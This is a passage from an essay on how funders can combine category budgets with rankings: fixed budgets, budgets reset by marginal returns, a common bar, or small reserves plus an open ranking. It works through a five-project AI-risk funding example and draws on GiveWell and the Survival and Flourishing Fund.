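The theme rounds, which have separate evaluators, are closer to real category budgets. The fund wants them to support work that may not have found backing in earlier rounds, and an application can enter only one of them. A project that uses AI to cut carbon emissions could plausibly enter either the climate round or the Main Round. That choice determines who reads the application, which projects it competes with and how much money is available.

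### Three ways to combine budgets and rankings

Funders can keep specialists and some public commitments without fixing every category's budget in advance. They could start with category budgets and regularly move money to wherever the next grant would do more good. They could give specialist teams the same standard for approving grants instead of fixed sums. Or they could reserve a little money for each category and let grants from all categories compete for the rest in a single ranking.

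The table applies these designs to the five-project example, with $30 million to spend and the usual categories of misalignment, misuse and power concentration. Each figure is the number of basis points of expected harm a design prevents, which depends on whether managers count all of a project's benefits or only those in their own category.

| Design | All benefits counted | Only own category counted |
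|---|---|---|
| Fixed budgets of $10 million each | 53–61 | 51 |
| Budgets reset by marginal returns | 64 | 54 |
| One bar for specialist teams | 64 | 40 |
| $2 million reserved per category, rest ranked openly | 62.6–63.4 | 62.6 |

Suppose the funder resets the budgets, files B under misalignment, and has managers count every benefit. The managers start by funding B, C and D, for 53 basis points. The misalignment manager's next project is A (22), and the weakest funded project is C (14), so the funder moves $10 million from misuse to misalignment. At the next reset, E (18) replaces D (15), which brings the total to 64. If the funder files B under either of the other categories, one reset is enough. The funder reaches the same best allocation whichever label B gets, though the label affects how long that takes.

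If managers report only the benefits in their own category, the category labels have a lasting effect on what gets funded. The managers begin with A, C and D. At the first reset, E replaces D, for a total of 54. The process then stops because the misalignment manager counts only 14 of B's 24 basis points, no more than C achieves for misuse, so there seems to be no reason to move more money.

Resets also matter more for some categories than for others. In *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) pointed out that most grants in some categories are far above or far below the bar. A small change in the bar has little effect on those categories, but it matters more for GiveWell, whose marginal grants tend to be close to the bar. A funder should therefore ask managers for a list of possible grants with their estimated values, since the next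 grant alone may misrepresent the category.

A common bar makes delegation easier, because teams don't need to compete for a share of the budget before they start work. At a bar of 1.6 basis points per million dollars, A, B and E pass and C and D fail. GiveWell's malaria team works under a common bar. GiveWell says the team grew and specialised, then expanded beyond the two malaria interventions it had concentrated on. It now also funds research on the benefits and possible harms of newer interventions.

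But a bar does worst of all when teams ignore benefits outside their category. B is worth 1.4 basis points per million dollars to the misalignment team and 0.5 to each of the others, so no team funds it. The funder pays for A and E, prevents 40 basis points and has $10 million left over. It could lower the bar to spend the rest, but it still wouldn't know why every team rejected B. To avoid this, someone has to add up the value of shared projects across teams.

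Labels also affect how much searching and scrutiny each kind of project gets. A category with ten researchers will bring in more projects than one with two. Teams can also have different standards. If the misuse team overestimates everything by 20%, C appears to be worth 16.8 and passes the bar. Having staff from one team check another's estimates would help.

Public targets can add to the pressure. GiveWell aims to make at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032, or about $417 million a year. That is almost as much as it committed to all its programmes in 2025. GiveWell says the total will depend on the money available and on whether cost-effective programmes can grow, so the target is more a forecast than a category budget. But it still gives staff a reason to look harder for malaria grants, and perhaps to judge them more leniently.

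For small reserves, the table assumes the funder can pay for part of a project and get the same share of its benefit. If managers count only benefits in their own category, the reserves pay for $2 million each of A, C and D. The remaining $24 million pays for all of B, the rest of A and $6 million of E. Compared with the full ranking, this moves $4 million from E to C and D and reduces the total benefit by only 1.4 basis points. How managers count benefits makes almost no difference, because the money allocated by the open ranking pays for whatever they miss.

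Adding categories increases the total reserve. If the funder split misuse into two kinds of pandemic and gave each its own $2 million, another $2 million would move from E to C, reducing the total benefit by 0.8 basis points. The funder can prevent this by fixing the total reserve, say at $6 million, however many categories there are. Labels would still determine how that $6 million is divided, but would have no direct effect on the other $24 million.

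The reserves could do more good if managers spent them on things an open ranking tends to miss, such as looking for founders or making small first grants like the one to MATS. The funder could publish each reserve's size and results so outsiders could check them. Once a new organisation needed millions, it would have to compete with everything else for funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 plan has some of this structure. Its three theme rounds account for $6–12 million of an estimated $20–40 million, or 30%, and the Main Round is more open. But 30% is a large reserve, and it pays for whole grants rather than for finding new projects and bringing them up to the open round's standard.
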